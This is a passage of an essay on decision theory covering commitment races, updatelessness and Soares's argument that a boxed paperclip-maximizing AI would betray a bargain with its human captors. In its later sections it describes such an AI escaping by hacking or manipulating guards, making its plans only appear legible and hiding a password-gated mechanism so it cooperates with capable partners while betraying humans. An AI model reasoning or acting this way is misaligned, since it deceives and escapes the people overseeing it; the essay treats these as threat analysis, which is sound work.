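In the demand game, whichever side fixes its number first gets $9, provided the other side finds out and adapts. Both sides therefore want to commit before they learn what the other has done. Daniel Kokotajlo warned about these "commitment races" in 2019. An agent in such a race may commit after very little thought, because thinking about its opponent could reveal that the opponent has already committed.

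Suppose two agents expect to get $5 each from an even split if they wait, but each believes there is a 60% chance that the other will give in to a demand for $9. Demanding $9 then has an expected value of 0.6 × $9 = $5.40, so both commit to it and get nothing, just as two drivers who reason this way in Chicken crash.

Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on being updateless about logic, argues that updatelessness doesn't solve most problems of this kind and may make them worse. Each agent above did what looked best according to its early beliefs, which is what the theory recommends. In Soto's view, an agent that lets its action depend on what it learns about its opponent can avoid a crash, but an opponent who expects this can exploit it. Ignoring what it learns prevents this exploitation but leaves the agent stuck with whatever it believed when it chose its policy.

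An opponent could still influence an agent that learns everything before deciding which facts to use, because that decision would depend on what the agent had learned. No rule for choosing what to ignore works for every set of starting beliefs.

Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent still learns, but responds to new information as its earlier self would have wanted. Information therefore shouldn't harm it unless another agent punishes it for knowing something and is itself worse off for doing so. Soto agrees that the agent can learn whatever it likes, but worries about which facts its actions should depend on. Two agents with different early beliefs can answer this differently, and their policies may then clash.

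Soto disputes another common reply, that sufficiently intelligent agents will find a way to avoid outcomes that are bad for both. Soto argues that this gets harder as the agents become more capable, like beating a copy of oneself at Go, because each side also gets better at tricking the other. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* notes that a conflict always looks wasteful in hindsight, because both sides could have settled on something better, but that each side's best strategy in advance, given what it knew, may not have avoided it.

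A more modest proposal is to be updateless about observations but not about calculations. Thinking would then never count against an agent, so it would have no reason to commit before thinking. But it would lose out in some problems. It would refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging with a logical coin whose result it had calculated, and it would take both boxes from Drescher's predictor. The commenter who proposed this accepts these losses because such problems seem rare. Soto isn't convinced that other agents would give up the same advantages.

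An agent can also make bullying unprofitable without refusing every unequal deal. In the demand game, it could offer an even split and answer a demand for 9 by writing 1 only half the time. The bully then gets $4.50 on average, less than the $5 from an even split. Against that demand, the agent earns 50 cents less on average than if it always gave in, but a bully who understands the policy won't demand 9.

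This works well if both sides agree on what is fair. If each thinks it deserves 6, each may treat the other's demand as bullying and punish it. Soto accepts that practical methods might nearly eliminate the problem for the agents that actually exist, but he denies that updatelessness guarantees this. The demand game supports him, because two updateless agents can each follow their theory correctly and still get nothing.

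### A weaker party that can't predict the stronger one

The human who wrote 9 couldn't simulate her opponent, but she could foresee its reply because she had already fixed her own move. A weaker party is in a much worse position if the stronger one moves last. Soares wrote about this case in response to suggestions that a superintelligent AI might leave humanity part of the universe because agents that follow functional decision theory cooperate with each other.

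His example is an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. Humans have it locked up and offer to release it if it will later spend half the universe's resources on what they want. Soares expects that a real AI of this kind would simply get past its guards by hacking or manipulating them. But he sets that aside to examine the bargain:

1. The AI will keep its side only if doing so gets it more paperclips.
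2. It gets more paperclips that way only if the humans' decision to release it depends on whether it will keep its side.
3. The humans can't read its mind well enough to tell. They guess that there is a 50% chance it will pay, which gives them a quarter of the universe on average, and they release it because the alternatives look worse.
4. They would have made the same guess about an AI that looked the same to them and was going to betray them.
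5. Betrayal therefore doesn't reduce the AI's chance of release, and it doubles the number of paperclips.

The calculation from the cap game applies here too. Let g be the probability that the humans release an AI that will keep the bargain, and k the probability that they release one that will break it. If the AI has to give up a share s of the universe, keeping the bargain is worth g × (1 − s) to it and breaking it is worth k. When s is one half, the AI keeps the bargain only if g is more than twice k. If the humans are guessing, g equals k, so the AI breaks it.

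Soares argues that the AI will consider its own particular code and ask whether the humans could have detected a betrayal in it. Even if people are better than chance at approving safe AIs in general, that doesn't help. The AI has a reason to make its plans easy for humans to read, but a stronger reason to make its plans only look easy to read, because then it gets released and keeps everything.

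An AI could even make itself trustworthy to some partners but not to others. In one of Soares's examples, the AI hides a small mechanism in a part of its mind that humans don't understand. The mechanism makes the AI cooperate only with those who can read its mind well enough to find a password. The AI then cooperates with a more capable partner, who finds the password, and betrays the humans.

Humans who could read the AI well enough would still have to specify what they wanted done with their half in terms the AI couldn't misinterpret, and check that no hidden part of it would later cancel the agreement. A rival AI might also offer the first one a better bargain. Soares suspects that anyone able to solve these problems could build an AI that does what people want without a bargain.

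Soares allows that an agent might cooperate with someone who can't tell the difference, if enough others would punish it for defecting. Suppose 10% of the players an agent meets are rocks marked "cooperate", and the other 90% cooperate only with agents that cooperate both with them and with rocks. With the payoffs of the cap game, always cooperating is worth 3. Defecting against the rocks is worth 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3, because the other players then defect. Soares doubts that the universe contains enough such players to outweigh half of everything within reach.

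The strongest reply to Soares is the first comment on his post. The commenter accepts his argument about large shares of an AI's resources but says it fails for very small ones. The commenter thinks a misaligned AI is fairly likely to devote between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources to what living humans want, and says much of Soares's post is about half the universe.

The size of the share does matter. If s is one millionth and k is 50%, keeping the bargain is better for the AI as soon as g is above 50.00005%, so the humans' decision needs to depend only very slightly on what the AI will do. Soares considers the case of a single star system and argues that we shouldn't expect even this much dependence. The AI could study how the humans made their decision and become almost certain that they had looked in the wrong place. It would need about as much evidence as 75 coin tosses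 provide, which he thinks is feasible for an agent willing to use a star's worth of resources on the question.

That answer is least convincing for the shares the commenter has in mind. A millionth corresponds to only about 20 coin tosses, but the smaller the share, the more certain the AI must be before betrayal is worthwhile, and becoming certain takes resources. If investigating would use up more than the share, the AI may do better to hand the share over. But this still assumes some chance that the humans' decision depended on the AI's later choice. If they would have released it anyway, g equals k and no share is small enough to be worth handing over.

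The AI might also give humans something for other reasons. Soares himself raises the possibility that it would store scans of human brains in case it later meets aliens who would buy them. Its training might also leave it with some concern for people, though he thinks this is about as hard to achieve as making it safe. Neither reason depends on humans predicting the AI. The commenter warns that an AI willing to spend a tiny share of its resources on humans could still kill hundreds of millions of them while taking control of the rest.
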